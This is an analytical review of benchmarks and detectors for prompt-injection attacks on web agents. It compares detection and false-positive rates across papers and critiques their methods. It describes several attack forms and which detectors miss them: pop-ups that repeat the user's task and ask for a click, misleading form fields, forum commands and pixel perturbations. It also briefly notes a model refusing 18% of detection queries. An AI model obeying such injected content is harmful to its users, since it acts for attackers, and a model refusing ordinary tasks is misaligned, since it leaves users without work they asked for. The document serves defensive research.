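A segment counted as having an explicit instruction only if both labellers said it had one, so the 390 segments without one include any they disagreed about. The distinction isn't always sharp. For example, a VPI-Bench message that politely asks for a company's bank details, as a real colleague might, counts as an explicit instruction.

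The 2,707 harmless segments fall into the same four categories as the attacked ones:

- 806 comments and issue reports from the mock Reddit and GitLab sites in VisualWebArena and WebArena
- 173 emails and text messages from two public datasets for training spam filters
- 226 captions that a model wrote for ordinary images in VisualWebArena
- 1,502 pieces of interface text from VisualWebArena and Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks on saved pages from real websites

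The 948 harmless images are 226 product images and 722 screenshots. The screenshots show only 361 different pages, each appearing once with numbered boxes around the clickable elements and once without.

Liu and colleagues argue that, because the harmless and attacked texts come from the same categories, a low false-positive rate shows that a detector responds to attacks and not to differences between kinds of text. This is only partly true, because a harmless comment and an attacked comment still come from different pages and different writers. Chen and colleagues built *BrowseSafe++* from pairs of pages that differ only in the injection, and they list the lack of such pairs as a gap in the older benchmark.

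The emails are the weakest match. One harmless example in the paper is an old Enron email about California's power problems, while the attacked emails and messages were written to mislead an AI agent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their harmless emails and text messages may not resemble what a web agent reads.

The paper reports the number of explicit instructions only for the attacked segments, so readers can't tell how many of the harmless interface segments contain a command such as "sign in". If most of the harmless segments were plain descriptions, a detector that flagged every command might still have a low false-positive rate.

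The captions could have caused a similar problem, because one captioning model wrote the attacked captions and another wrote the harmless ones. Liu and colleagues checked this by having the first model caption the harmless images too. None of the text detectors flagged any of the new captions.

### How they ran the detectors

Two of the paper's 12 detectors are combinations of the others. The five text detectors are known-answer detection, PromptArmor, an embedding classifier, Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel. The five image detectors are prompted GPT-4o, prompted LLaVA-1.5-7B, a fine-tuned LLaVA, JailGuard and a classifier on CLIP embeddings.

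None of the trained detectors had learned from attacks on web agents. The text detectors were trained on general prompt injections, and the two trained image detectors on everyday photographs and 1,000 malicious images from JailGuard's collection. The test therefore measures how well existing detectors transfer to the web, which a developer who downloads one needs to know, but not how good a detector could become with suitable training.

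Each detector judged one segment or one image at a time. The text detectors didn't receive the page around the segment, and no detector received the user's task. The missing context probably lowered some of the scores. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with several of the same authors, reports that a language model has limited accuracy when it judges a segment alone. WebSentinel also gives the model the rest of the page, because a second address field, for example, looks suspicious only to a reader who can see the original.

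### Results on text

Known-answer detection and the embedding classifier caught none of the 991 attacked segments. The next table gives the share of segments that the other three detectors flagged, and the share that at least one of the five flagged.

| Segments | Number | PromptArmor | Prompt Guard 2 | DataSentinel | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VWA-Adv captions, explicit instruction | 94 | 40% | 13% | 10% | 40% |
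| VWA-Adv captions, no explicit instruction | 204 | 0% | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| EIA, explicit instruction | 62 | 92% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| EIA, no explicit instruction | 186 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pop-up | 216 | 1% | 0.5% | 0% | 1% |
| WASP | 84 | 61% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| VPI-Bench emails and messages | 31 | 55% | 0% | 39% | 71% |
| VPI-Bench interface text | 114 | 96% | 0% | 86% | 98% |
| All attacked segments | 991 | 27.7% | 9.3% | 18.2% | 30.8% |
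| Harmless segments | 2,707 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

PromptArmor (here, GPT-4o with a short prompt) was the best of the five detectors. It flagged three harmless segments, so its actual false-positive rate per segment could be as high as about 0.3%. The rate per page would be higher.

With GPT-4 as the detection model, known-answer detection had caught at least 88% of the strongest attacks on short language tasks. For the web-agent benchmark, Liu and colleagues used Mistral-7B instead. The attacks on web agents apparently didn't stop it from repeating the secret key, perhaps because a request to click something gives a chatbot little to do. DataSentinel's model, which injected instructions can more easily stop from repeating the key, caught 180 segments.

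The three useful detectors' results differed most on WASP. Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel caught almost every explicit instruction in EIA but none in WASP, although the published examples from both sets are urgent, emphatic commands. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The EIA example tries to make the agent reveal the task it was given, a common aim in general prompt injection datasets, while the WASP example tries to make it do something ordinary on a forum, such as vote on a post. The training data may therefore have prepared the detectors for EIA and not for WASP, but nobody has tested this.

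The 61% for PromptArmor on WASP is also less certain than it looks. Liu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 50% to 71%, which assumes 84 independent examples. But *ceLLMate* (2025) reports that WASP has only 21 attacker goals, with two user tasks on each website. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes the 84 cases as combinations of user tasks, injected tasks and two formats, so each goal should appear four times. If PromptArmor always gave the same answer to all four versions of a goal, the interval would be roughly 40% to 80%. In a separate experiment with rewritten attacks, Liu and colleagues report 70% for PromptArmor on the original WASP attacks, and they don't explain the difference.

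The VPI-Bench emails and messages number only 31, so the 55% in that row could easily be 40% or 70%.

### What the 28% average means

PromptArmor's average in the paper is 0.2765. Multiplying each detection rate by the number of segments gives the counts behind it:

38 + 57 + 2 + 51 + 17 + 109 = 274

The detector caught 274 of the 991 segments, or 27.65%. All 274 contained explicit instructions, and they came from VWA-Adv, EIA, Pop-up, WASP, the VPI-Bench emails and the VPI-Bench interface text. It caught none of the segments without explicit instructions. Every segment counts equally, so larger sets have more influence on the overall rate.

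A different selection of segments changes the result a great deal.

| Segments included | PromptArmor | DataSentinel | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 991 | 27.6% | 18.2% | 9.3% |
| The 601 with explicit instructions | 45.6% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
| The same without Pop-up (385) | 70.6% | 46.8% | 19.2% |
| The 390 without explicit instructions | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |

If each of the eight rows of attacks in the earlier table counted equally, PromptArmor's average would be 43%.

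None of these figures is the share of real attacks that PromptArmor would catch. The benchmark has 216 pop-ups and 84 WASP posts because of how the attacks' developers built their sets, not because attackers prefer pop-ups. The results for each attack are more useful, because a developer worried about commands in forum comments can look at the WASP row, and one worried about misleading form labels can see that no text detector caught any.

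An attacker who knows that an agent uses one of these detectors would avoid the kinds of attack it catches, so a detector's results on the kinds it misses most may matter more than its average.

### Why pop-ups fool text detectors

PromptArmor caught only two of the 216 Pop-up segments, although all of them contain an explicit instruction. GPT-4o caught 163 of the 216 screenshots showing the same pop-ups, or 75%. PromptArmor also used GPT-4o here, with almost the same prompt, so the main difference was the form of the input.

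Zhang and colleagues, who designed the attack, built each pop-up from a few standard parts. By default, the heading briefly summarizes the user's own request, and the instruction beneath it is to click a particular element. On its own, this text reads like a button on an ordinary site. Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the additional text obscures the instruction.

Giving a text detector the user's task might not help either. The pop-up's heading repeats the task, so a detector that looks for unrelated instructions would probably treat the pop-up as relevant.

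In the screenshot, the pop-up is a box that doesn't belong to the page's design. Liu and colleagues attribute the better result to such visible changes in the page's structure. A separate test in *SnapGuard* supports this. It reran the detectors on a slightly larger version of the benchmark's images, and GPT-4o caught 84% of the Pop-up screenshots. PromptArmor, given all the text extracted from each screenshot, caught none. The surrounding text was therefore not enough to detect the attacks, although the extraction software may have misread some pop-ups.

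One caveat to the 75% is that the benchmark has no separate category for clean pages with pop-ups, such as the cookie notices and newsletter offers common on real sites. GPT-4o flagged only two of the 722 harmless screenshots, but without a set of such pages, a detector that flagged every unusual box could look more discerning than it is. Wang and colleagues later collected 70 of these pages for their own tests.

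The poor result on text is partly due to pop-up attacks, which lower PromptArmor's detection rate on explicit instructions from 71% to 46%. Few real attackers could produce pop-ups like these. The example in *WAInjectBench* follows Zhang and colleagues' default pop-up, which only an attacker who knows the user's request could write.

### Results on images

LLaVA with a prompt labelled every image harmless. The table gives the share of images that the other detectors flagged.

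| Images | Number | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned LLaVA | JailGuard | CLIP classifier | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VWA-Adv product images | 298 | 3% | 9% | 13% | 9% | 29% |
| VWA-Adv screenshots | 283 | 0% | 8% | 4% | 0% | 12% |
| EIA screenshots | 496 | 78% | 30% | 6% | 0% | 84% |
| Pop-up screenshots | 216 | 75% | 58% | 8% | 0% | 85% |
| WASP screenshots | 84 | 93% | 57% | 4% | 0% | 100% |
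| WebInject screenshots | 500 | 0% | 6% | 5% | 2% | 13% |
| VPI-Bench screenshots | 145 | 94% | 11% | 8% | 14% | 95% |
| All attacked images | 2,022 | 38% | 21% | 7% | 3% | 50% |
| Harmless product images | 226 | 0% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Harmless screenshots | 722 | 0.3% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 16.8% |

GPT-4o's average of 38% combines two very different results. It caught 762 of the 941 screenshots from EIA, Pop-up, WASP and VPI-Bench, or 81%. These attacks add something a person could see, or at least something GPT-4o could read. It caught 9 of the 1,081 images from VWA-Adv and WebInject, which change pixels too slightly for a person to notice. More than half of the 941 screenshots come from EIA. These repeat 62 instructions in eight positions each, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

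Neither the fine-tuned LLaVA nor JailGuard did better than chance at detecting WebInject. The fine-tuned LLaVA flagged 6% of the WebInject screenshots and 12% of the harmless ones, so the attack made a flag less likely, if anything. JailGuard flagged about 5% of both, even though its method is meant for small pixel changes like these.

Text and image detectors had different strengths. For WASP, GPT-4o caught 93% of the screenshots but only 61% of the text segments. It caught 92% of EIA's explicit instructions as text but 78% as screenshots, probably because EIA's injected fields are designed to blend in with the page. PromptArmor caught 40% of the VWA-Adv captions that contained an explicit instruction, while GPT-4o flagged just 3% of all the altered product images. An agent that reads both text and screenshots could therefore benefit from checking both.

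That would still leave EIA's misleading form labels undetected, because they don't change the screenshot. WebInject and a false price in a caption would also usually go undetected.

### Combining the detectors

Liu and colleagues tried two ways to combine the detectors for each kind of input. One flags an input if any of the five detectors flags it, and the other requires a majority.

Flagging a text segment when any of the five detectors flagged it raised the detection rate to 30.8%, from 27.7% with PromptArmor alone. The combination caught 31 more attacks and raised 43 more false alarms. Most of the additional attacks were VWA-Adv captions without explicit instructions, which only Prompt Guard 2 flagged. The combination's 46 false alarms equal the sum of the five detectors' separate counts, so no two detectors flagged the same harmless segment.

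Combining the detectors increased false positives much more for images than for text. Flagging a screenshot whenever any detector flagged it raised the detection rate on the four visible attacks from 81% with GPT-4o alone to 87%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 0.3% to 16.8%. Liu and colleagues describe the increase in false positives as slight, which is fair for text but not for images. They also report detecting 84% to 100% of screenshots with visible attacks, but those figures come from this combination and its 16.8% false-positive rate.

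Majority voting removed all the false alarms but also most of the detections. It caught 5.9% of the attacked segments and 1.2% of the attacked images. This is a poor test of voting, because two of the five text detectors caught no attacks. Voting could therefore catch a text attack only when PromptArmor, Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel all flagged it, which happened almost only for EIA.

A rule that required two votes would have worked better. Based on the published rates, it would have caught 183 attacked segments with no false alarms, while DataSentinel alone caught 180 with 29 false alarms. It would still have caught far fewer than PromptArmor, which raised only three false alarms.

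### Would other thresholds help?

Four of the detectors compare a score with an adjustable threshold, so a bad choice of threshold could have caused their poor results. Liu and colleagues checked this by calculating the AUROC and the detection rates at fixed false-positive rates.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 0.5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding classifier | 0.52 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 11.9% |
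| CLIP classifier | 0.61 | 3.8% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| JailGuard | 0.53 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned LLaVA | 0.61 | 2.4% | 4.3% | 14.4% |

The paper's table labels the last two columns 0.1% and 0.01%, but its text gives 1% and 5%. Only the figures in the text fit the detection rates, which rise from left to right.

Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 and a TPR equal to the FPR. JailGuard is slightly worse than guessing at all three limits, and no threshold would make any of the four useful.

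This analysis leaves out Prompt Guard 2, although that detector also produces a score. Its default threshold may be too high for web text, since it flagged only 0.4% of the harmless segments. In Liu's tests on tool outputs, it caught more than half of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Its 9% detection rate in *WAInjectBench* was measured at the default threshold, and a developer who adjusted that threshold might do better.

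### Training on one attack and testing on the others

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training on web attacks would help. They split each attack's examples and the harmless examples in half, trained the embedding classifiers on one half of a single attack's examples, and tested them on the other halves of all the attacks' examples.

The text classifier that had caught no WASP segments caught 90% of them after training on WASP, but it still caught no segments from any other attack. It raised no false alarms, whichever attack it was trained on.

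The 90% probably overstates what the classifier learned. WASP's 84 segments come from 21 goals, so a random split would usually put versions of the same goal in both halves. A fairer split would keep all versions of a goal in the same half.

Training the image classifier on one attack sometimes helped it detect others. After training on EIA, it caught more screenshots from WASP and VPI-Bench, but it also flagged 11% of the harmless screenshots. After training on VWA-Adv, it flagged 20% of the harmless screenshots. Training on WASP, WebInject or VPI-Bench kept false alarms between 0% and 3%, but the classifier then did poorly on other attacks.

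This is good evidence that an embedding classifier trained on one kind of web attack won't recognise another, but weaker evidence about training in general. The published results cover only the two embedding classifiers, which were among the weakest detectors to begin with, and a fine-tuned language model might learn something more general. A developer would also train on every known attack and need the detector to catch new ones. To test that, Liu and colleagues would have had to train on all but one attack and test on the one left out.

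### Results with other models

The strongest model in the benchmark is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The prompt allowed it to answer only 0 or 1, without writing out any reasoning. The model's age and this restriction may partly explain its failures on misleading captions and form labels.

GPT-4o was also slow. Liu and colleagues didn't measure speed, but *SnapGuard* reports an average of 14.5 seconds per image. The agents in the *WebAgentGuard* tests took far less time than that to produce an action, so checking every screenshot with GPT-4o would delay the agent even if the check ran in parallel.

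*MPIDetector* (Li and Li, 2026) tested three other models on samples from the benchmark. It gave each model four worked examples and counted a verdict of "suspicious" as a flag. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught all 210 attacked texts but also flagged 30 of the 120 harmless ones. This suggests that a model more inclined to flag text can catch misleading text that contains no command, but with far too many false alarms for a web agent. However, the numbers of hits and false alarms for all three models are multiples of 30. This would be a strange coincidence if the models had judged each text separately, so the result needs checking.

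Li and Li also wrote a prompt for WebInject that describes the kind of visual noise to look for. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 499 of 500 WebInject screenshots with this prompt, and about two thirds with a general one. None of the 500 harmless images caused a false alarm, but most of them were photographs of people doing yoga, so the test doesn't show whether the model can tell an attacked web page from a clean one.

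Newer models do much better at finding injections in whole pages. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on *BrowseSafe++*, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In the HTML view, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the attacked pages, judging by its published accuracy and false-positive rate, and flagged 14% of the clean ones. The 97% isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 28%, because the pages and attacks were different and *BrowseSafe++* includes only injections that contain an instruction.

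## Why do studies disagree about the same detectors?

Studies disagree mainly because they gave the detectors different inputs, and partly because they used different examples of the same attack. One detector caught 90% of the VPI-Bench attacks in one paper and none in another.

Three papers ran some of the same detectors on attacks with the same names, but gave them different inputs. *WAInjectBench* (Liu and colleagues) gave the text detectors short segments of a page, *WebSentinel* (Wang and colleagues, February 2026) gave them the text of whole pages, and *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave them a simplified version of each page's HTML. WebSentinel and WARD are also the names of new detectors, but the results below are for the older detectors used as baselines.

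### The conflicting results

The table gives the share of attacked examples that each detector flagged. BrowseSafe is a language model fine-tuned in 2025 to find injections in HTML pages. A dash means the paper didn't test the detector.

| Attack | Detector | *WAInjectBench* | *WebSentinel*, whole pages | *WARD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | DataSentinel | 98% with explicit instructions, 0% without | 100% | 57% |
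| EIA | PromptArmor | 92% with, 0% without | 98% | 99% |
| EIA | Prompt Guard 2 | 100% with, 0% without | – | 0.8% |
| EIA | BrowseSafe | – | 26% | 95% |
| Pop-up | DataSentinel | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| Pop-up | PromptArmor | 1% | 35% | 88% |
| Pop-up | Prompt Guard 2 | 0.5% | – | 0.3% |
| Pop-up | BrowseSafe | – | 13% | 0% |
| WASP | DataSentinel | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| WASP | PromptArmor | 61% | 92% | 99% |
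| WASP | Prompt Guard 2 | 0% | – | 0% |
| WASP | BrowseSafe | – | 93% | 67% |
| VPI-Bench | DataSentinel | 76% | 21% | 0% |
| VPI-Bench | PromptArmor | 87% | 80% | 8% |
| VPI-Bench | Prompt Guard 2 | 0% | – | 8% |
| VPI-Bench | BrowseSafe | – | 90% | 0% |

The papers and their appendices document some of the differences between the tests and leave others open.

| | *WAInjectBench* | *WebSentinel* | *WARD* |
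|---|---|---|---|
| Input to text detectors | Plain text segments | Whole pages, then extracted pieces of HTML | Page text with tag names |
| EIA examples | 248, of which 62 with explicit instructions | 2,542, share with explicit instructions not given | 1,414, share not given |
| Pop-up examples | 216 | 216 | 2,682, with the pop-up only in the screenshot |
| VPI-Bench examples | 145 | 144 | 306, some with the attack only in the screenshot |
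| Harmless examples | 2,707 segments | 1,252 pages | None for EIA, WASP or VPI-Bench |
| PromptArmor's judge model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Not given |
| PromptArmor's prompt | Published | Not given | Not given |
| Treatment of overlong pages | Not needed | Not given | Not given |

### Whole pages or pieces

*WAInjectBench* and *WebSentinel* share several authors, and their results for screenshots agree almost exactly. In both papers, GPT-4o caught 75% of the Pop-up screenshots, 93% of those from WASP and 94% of those from VPI-Bench. Both papers therefore probably used the same attacked pages, so the difference in their text results for these three attacks must come from how the detectors received the text.

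The clearest disagreement is over DataSentinel. Both papers tested the publicly released model, but in one it caught none of the Pop-up and WASP segments, and in the other it caught all of the Pop-up and WASP pages. It also flagged almost every clean page of the same kinds, so it was no better at finding attacks in the second paper. The length of the pages may be the reason, because DataSentinel also flagged most of the long harmless documents in LongPIBench.

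Wang and colleagues also tested the detectors on pieces extracted from the same pages, such as forms, comments and pop-ups. They counted a page as flagged if the detector flagged any piece of it. This is the best available test of how input size affects detection, because the pages and detectors stay the same.

| Detector and input | Pop-up attacks caught | Clean pages with pop-ups flagged | VPI-Bench attacks caught | Clean email and message pages flagged |
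|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, whole page | 35% | 13% | 80% | 2% |
| PromptArmor, pieces | 44% | 23% | 86% | 1% |
| DataSentinel, whole page | 100% | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| DataSentinel, pieces | 100% | 91% | 58% | 32% |
| BrowseSafe, whole page | 13% | 0% | 90% | 1% |
| BrowseSafe, pieces | 25% | 0% | 96% | 2% |

Smaller inputs helped all three detectors catch more VPI-Bench attacks, but PromptArmor also raised more false alarms on clean pages with pop-ups.

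Input size can't be the whole explanation, since PromptArmor caught 44% of the Pop-up pages from their pieces but only 1% of the *WAInjectBench* segments. Some of the 44% could be false alarms on other parts of the page, because these pages contain about 19 forms and comments each. But Wang and colleagues measured how much the flagged pieces overlapped with the injected one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.305, so PromptArmor must have flagged the pop-up itself on at least 30% of the pages. The pieces in *WebSentinel* are HTML code, whereas the *WAInjectBench* segments contain only the words, so the code around a pop-up probably helped PromptArmor recognise it.

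HTML code seems to make DataSentinel raise more false alarms. It flagged 2% of the harmless comments and issue reports in *WAInjectBench*, which were plain text, and 50% of the harmless comments in *WebSentinel*, which contained HTML. Both papers took these from the same mock Reddit and GitLab sites, but they may not have used the same comments.

A page's code can reveal even an attack that adds no words. PromptArmor caught 89% of the WebInject pages and flagged only 2% of the same pages before the attack, while GPT-4o caught almost none from the screenshots. PromptArmor's input probably included the script that changes the pixels. None of the clean pages contained a script like that, so the test doesn't show whether PromptArmor would also flag ordinary sites that use similar scripts to draw graphics.

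### Recall without false alarms

DataSentinel's results also show why recall means little without a false-positive rate. *WARD* doesn't list false-positive rates for its detection tests, but where a test has equal numbers of attacked and harmless pages, they follow from the published figures:

FPR = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

| Test of DataSentinel | Attacked examples flagged | Harmless examples flagged |
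|---|---|---|
| *WAInjectBench*, EIA with explicit instructions | 98% | 0.5% of interface text |
| *WebSentinel*, EIA | 100% | 100% of similar clean pages |
| *WebSentinel*, WebInject | 28.5% | 28.5% of the same pages before the attack |
| *WARD*, Pop-up | 48.8% | 48.9% |
| *WARD*, the paper's own test set | 43% | 30% |
| *WARD*, EIA | 57% | Not tested |

Recall alone doesn't show whether a detector can tell attacked text from harmless text. The detector with 98% recall can, while the one with 100% recall flags everything. The 57% in the last row could be a moderately good result or no better than chance.

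DataSentinel's detection rate of 20.8% on VPI-Bench, reported in *WebSentinel*, is just as uninformative. Of the 144 attacked pages, 30 (also 20.8%) contain an email or message, and the others contain a pop-up. DataSentinel also flagged every clean email and message page, so it probably flagged pages because they contained an email or message, whether or not they contained an attack.

In *WARD*, PromptArmor flagged 88% of the Pop-up attacks, but it also flagged 88% of the clean pages, and its accuracy was 49.8%. Cao and colleagues list these pop-ups as present only in the screenshots, which a text detector never receives. Comparing this 88% with the 1% in *WAInjectBench* therefore doesn't show whether PromptArmor can detect pop-ups.

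### Different examples of the same attack

Some EIA attacks are much easier to detect than others. GPT-4o caught 78% of the EIA screenshots in *WAInjectBench*, all of which contain explicit instructions, but only 15% of those in *WebSentinel*. Only a quarter of the text segments in *WAInjectBench* contain explicit instructions. If the same were true of the EIA pages in *WebSentinel*, and GPT-4o caught 78% of those with explicit instructions and none of the rest, it would catch about 19% overall, close to the actual 15%.

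BrowseSafe caught 26% of the EIA pages in *WebSentinel* and 95% in *WARD*. The same explanation could account for this gap if almost all the EIA pages in *WARD* contain explicit instructions, but neither paper reports how many do. The explanation doesn't fit PromptArmor, which caught 98% of the EIA pages in *WebSentinel* but none of the segments without explicit instructions in *WAInjectBench*. Here too, the surrounding code may have exposed the attack, since the fields EIA adds are often invisible or duplicate a real one.

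*WARD* uses VPI-Bench attacks that appear only in the screenshot and others that also appear in the text, but does not say how many there are of each. If most appear only in the screenshot, that would explain why BrowseSafe and DataSentinel caught none and PromptArmor caught 8%. However, the first version of Prompt Guard flagged 77% of the same examples, so more of the attacks may appear in the text than the other results suggest.

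Studies also disagree because definitions of an attack differ. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta's documentation for the detector, defines an attack as text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped its "injection" label because it found the category too broad to be useful. Misleading form labels fall outside Meta's definition, but the benchmarks still count a miss when the detector doesn't flag them.

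### Did the tests cut off long pages?

Two papers from largely the same group, released within a month of each other, report very different results for Prompt Guard 2 on EIA. It caught 93% of the EIA pages in *WebAgentGuard* (Chen et al., April 2026) but only 12 of 1,414, or under 1%, in *WARD*. Both papers probably used almost the same attacked pages, because the percentages in *WebAgentGuard* are consistent with a set of 1,415 pages.

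Truncating pages at Prompt Guard 2's 512-token limit could have caused this. Neither paper says whether the researchers split long pages into segments, as Meta advises. If they split the pages for *WebAgentGuard* but kept only the beginning of each page for *WARD*, Prompt Guard 2 would have missed most of the injections further down. Newer general-purpose models caught 95% to 100% of the attacks, so the simplified HTML must still have contained them.

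Other results count against this explanation. The first Prompt Guard has the same 512-token limit but scored about the same in both papers, at 11% and 12%. Llama Guard 3 Vision and GuardReasoner-VL have much longer context windows, but they dropped from 22% and 59% on EIA to zero, and in *WARD* they caught no attacks in any of the five test sets. The group may have changed how it ran the baselines, such as the prompts or how it read the models' answers, but the papers don't document such a change.

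### The judge, its prompt and the harmless pages

PromptArmor flagged 0.1% of the harmless segments in *WAInjectBench*, 1% to 13% of the clean pages in *WebSentinel*, depending on the group, and 45% of the harmless pages in *WARD*'s own test set. PromptArmor's results depend on which language model serves as its judge, and *WARD* doesn't name the one it used.

Harder harmless examples may account for some of that increase. For *WARD*, Cao and colleagues made them by inserting harmless pop-ups, banners and messages in the same places as the attacks. But GPT-5.4, which saw both the text and the screenshots, flagged under 2% of the clean pages in the Pop-up test, while PromptArmor flagged 88%. A weaker judge model or an unsuitable prompt therefore seems a likely cause of PromptArmor's higher rate.

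*WebSentinel* provides direct evidence that the prompt matters. With PromptArmor's prompt, GPT-4o missed 2% of the EIA pages and flagged 1% of the clean Mind2Web pages. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the page text with their own, longer prompt, it missed 62% and flagged 40%. That comparison was unfavourable to their prompt, which they had designed for judging one piece of a page at a time, and they may also have shortened the pages first. Even so, two studies that both report "GPT-4o as a judge" could get very different results if their prompts differ.

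### Newer models as judges

Newer general-purpose models did much better in *WARD* than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did in *WebAgentGuard*. These models were not trained specifically to detect injections, and they saw both the page text and the screenshot.

| Model | Paper | Pop-up caught | EIA caught | VPI-Bench caught | Harmless pages flagged, WARD's own test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | *WebAgentGuard* | 76% | 93% | 78% | – |
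| GPT-4.1 | *WebAgentGuard* | 80% | 97% | 70% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | *WARD* | 99.6% | 100% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | *WARD* | 97% | 97% | 94% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *WARD* | 99% | 95% | 88% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | *WARD* | 99.8% | 99.9% | 93% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | *WARD* | 99.7% | 100% | 95% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | *WARD* | 98% | 100% | 91% | 17% |

All six newer models also caught every WASP attack. The comparison is most reliable for EIA and VPI-Bench, where the two papers seem to have used nearly the same attacked pages. Even there, different prompts could explain part of the improvement. Gemini 3 Flash's false-positive rate may be misleadingly low, because Cao and colleagues used the same model to write the inserted texts for WARD's data.

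False alarm rates vary far more across tests than detection rates do. *WARD* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about 2% of the clean pages in its Pop-up test and 17% of the harmless pages in *WARD*'s own test set, while *BrowseSafe++* reports that the same model flagged 67% of clean pages when it read their HTML. The tests used different harmless pages and inputs, and probably different prompts, so these results can't show how much each contributed to the variation.

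## Do detectors built for web pages do better?

Detectors built for web pages do much better than the older general-purpose detectors, at least in tests by their developers. They catch few attacks that the newest general-purpose language models would miss, but the best of them raise fewer false alarms and use much smaller models.

Between November 2025 and May 2026, researchers released five detectors for web agents. BrowseSafe, WebAgentGuard and WARD are language models trained on web pages. WebSentinel picks out parts of a page that could contain an attack and has GPT-4o compare each one with the rest of the page. SnapGuard measures simple properties of a screenshot.

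### Training a guard on web pages

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) comes from Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. The researchers sampled 100,000 anonymised outputs from a browser agent with millions of users to find out what pages an agent reads. They then took text from real websites, wrapped it in generated HTML and added attacks to some of the pages. This gave them 11,039 pages for training and 3,680 for testing.

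Ordinary pages are full of things that an attacker might also use, such as hidden form fields, comments in the code and invisible text for screen readers. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues therefore put harmless examples of these, which they call distractors, into both the attacked and the harmless pages. Otherwise, a model could have learned to flag hidden fields and ignore the text in them. Models they trained without distractors memorised words that are common in attacks.

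The distractors also make the test harder. Across more than 20 models, balanced accuracy averaged 90% on pages without distractors and 81% on pages with three. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacked pages a detector flags and the share of clean pages it does not flag. The models also did worse when the attack was in the page's visible text than when it was in a hidden element.

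The three trained guards learned from very different data.

| | BrowseSafe | WebAgentGuard | WARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 11,039 | 5,375 | 177,585, plus two smaller sets |
| Source of the pages | Real text in generated HTML | Pages written by GPT-5 | 709 real websites and 10 imitation platforms |
| What the guard reads | HTML | Page text and screenshot | Page text and screenshot |
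| Harmless look-alikes | Hidden fields, code comments and similar | None described | Pop-ups, messages, posts and similar |
| Size of the model | 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active at a time | 4 or 8 billion | 0.8 or 2 billion |

For WebAgentGuard, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write pages on 164 topics. They made attacks by inserting requests from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary chatbot instructions, at random places in the pages. For WARD, Cao and colleagues sent an agent to carry out everyday tasks on popular websites and saved the pages it visited. They also built imitation email, messaging, shopping and social media sites, because attacks there would appear in what other people write.

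Both guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which they learned from examples written by a larger model. Chen and colleagues then trained both further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts. Most of the improvement came from the examples. Reinforcement learning helped the smaller guard catch only three more of the 306 attacks in VPI-Bench and the larger one ten more.

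### Results of the trained guards

The next table shows how BrowseSafe and some models available in 2025 did on BrowseSafe's own test pages. The false-positive rates follow from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Attacked pages flagged | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 84% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 80% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 28% |
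| gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety model from OpenAI | 66% | Under 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 22% | Under 1% |

BrowseSafe has the best balance of the two rates, but it isn't far ahead of GPT-5, which wasn't trained on these pages. The results for Sonnet 4.5 are harder to interpret because it refused to answer for 18% of the pages, and the researchers counted each refusal as a flag.

Press coverage somewhat overstated BrowseSafe's performance. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a detection rate of 91% and wrote that nearly 10% of attacks get through. The 91% matches BrowseSafe's balanced accuracy, but the detector missed 16% of attacks.

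Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues also trained versions of the detector without certain kinds of page and tested them on those pages. F1 was 0.905 with the ordinary split and 0.935 on websites missing from the training data, so new sites weren't a problem. It fell to 0.863 on new types of attack and to 0.788 when the attacks were in parts of the page where the training data had none. GPT-5 scored 0.855 on the ordinary test without any training for the task, so a developer who expects attacks in unfamiliar places might do better with a general model, although the 0.788 and 0.855 come from different selections of pages.

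Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues write that most of the models they tested would match or beat BrowseSafe after the same training. Their result is therefore better evidence that the training data is effective than that this particular model is.

The clearest evidence that such training works comes from comparing the same model before and after training. The table shows this comparison for the larger WebAgentGuard and the smaller WARD. Each pair of columns comes from one paper, and the two papers used different versions of the Pop-up test.

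| Test | WebAgentGuard, before | After | WARD, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up attacks caught | 23% | 90% | 74% | 100% |
| Clean pages in the Pop-up test flagged | Under 1% | About 8% | 22% | Under 0.1% |
| EIA attacks caught | 45% | 94% | 79% | 100% |
| VPI-Bench attacks caught | 42% | 88% | 68% | 100% |

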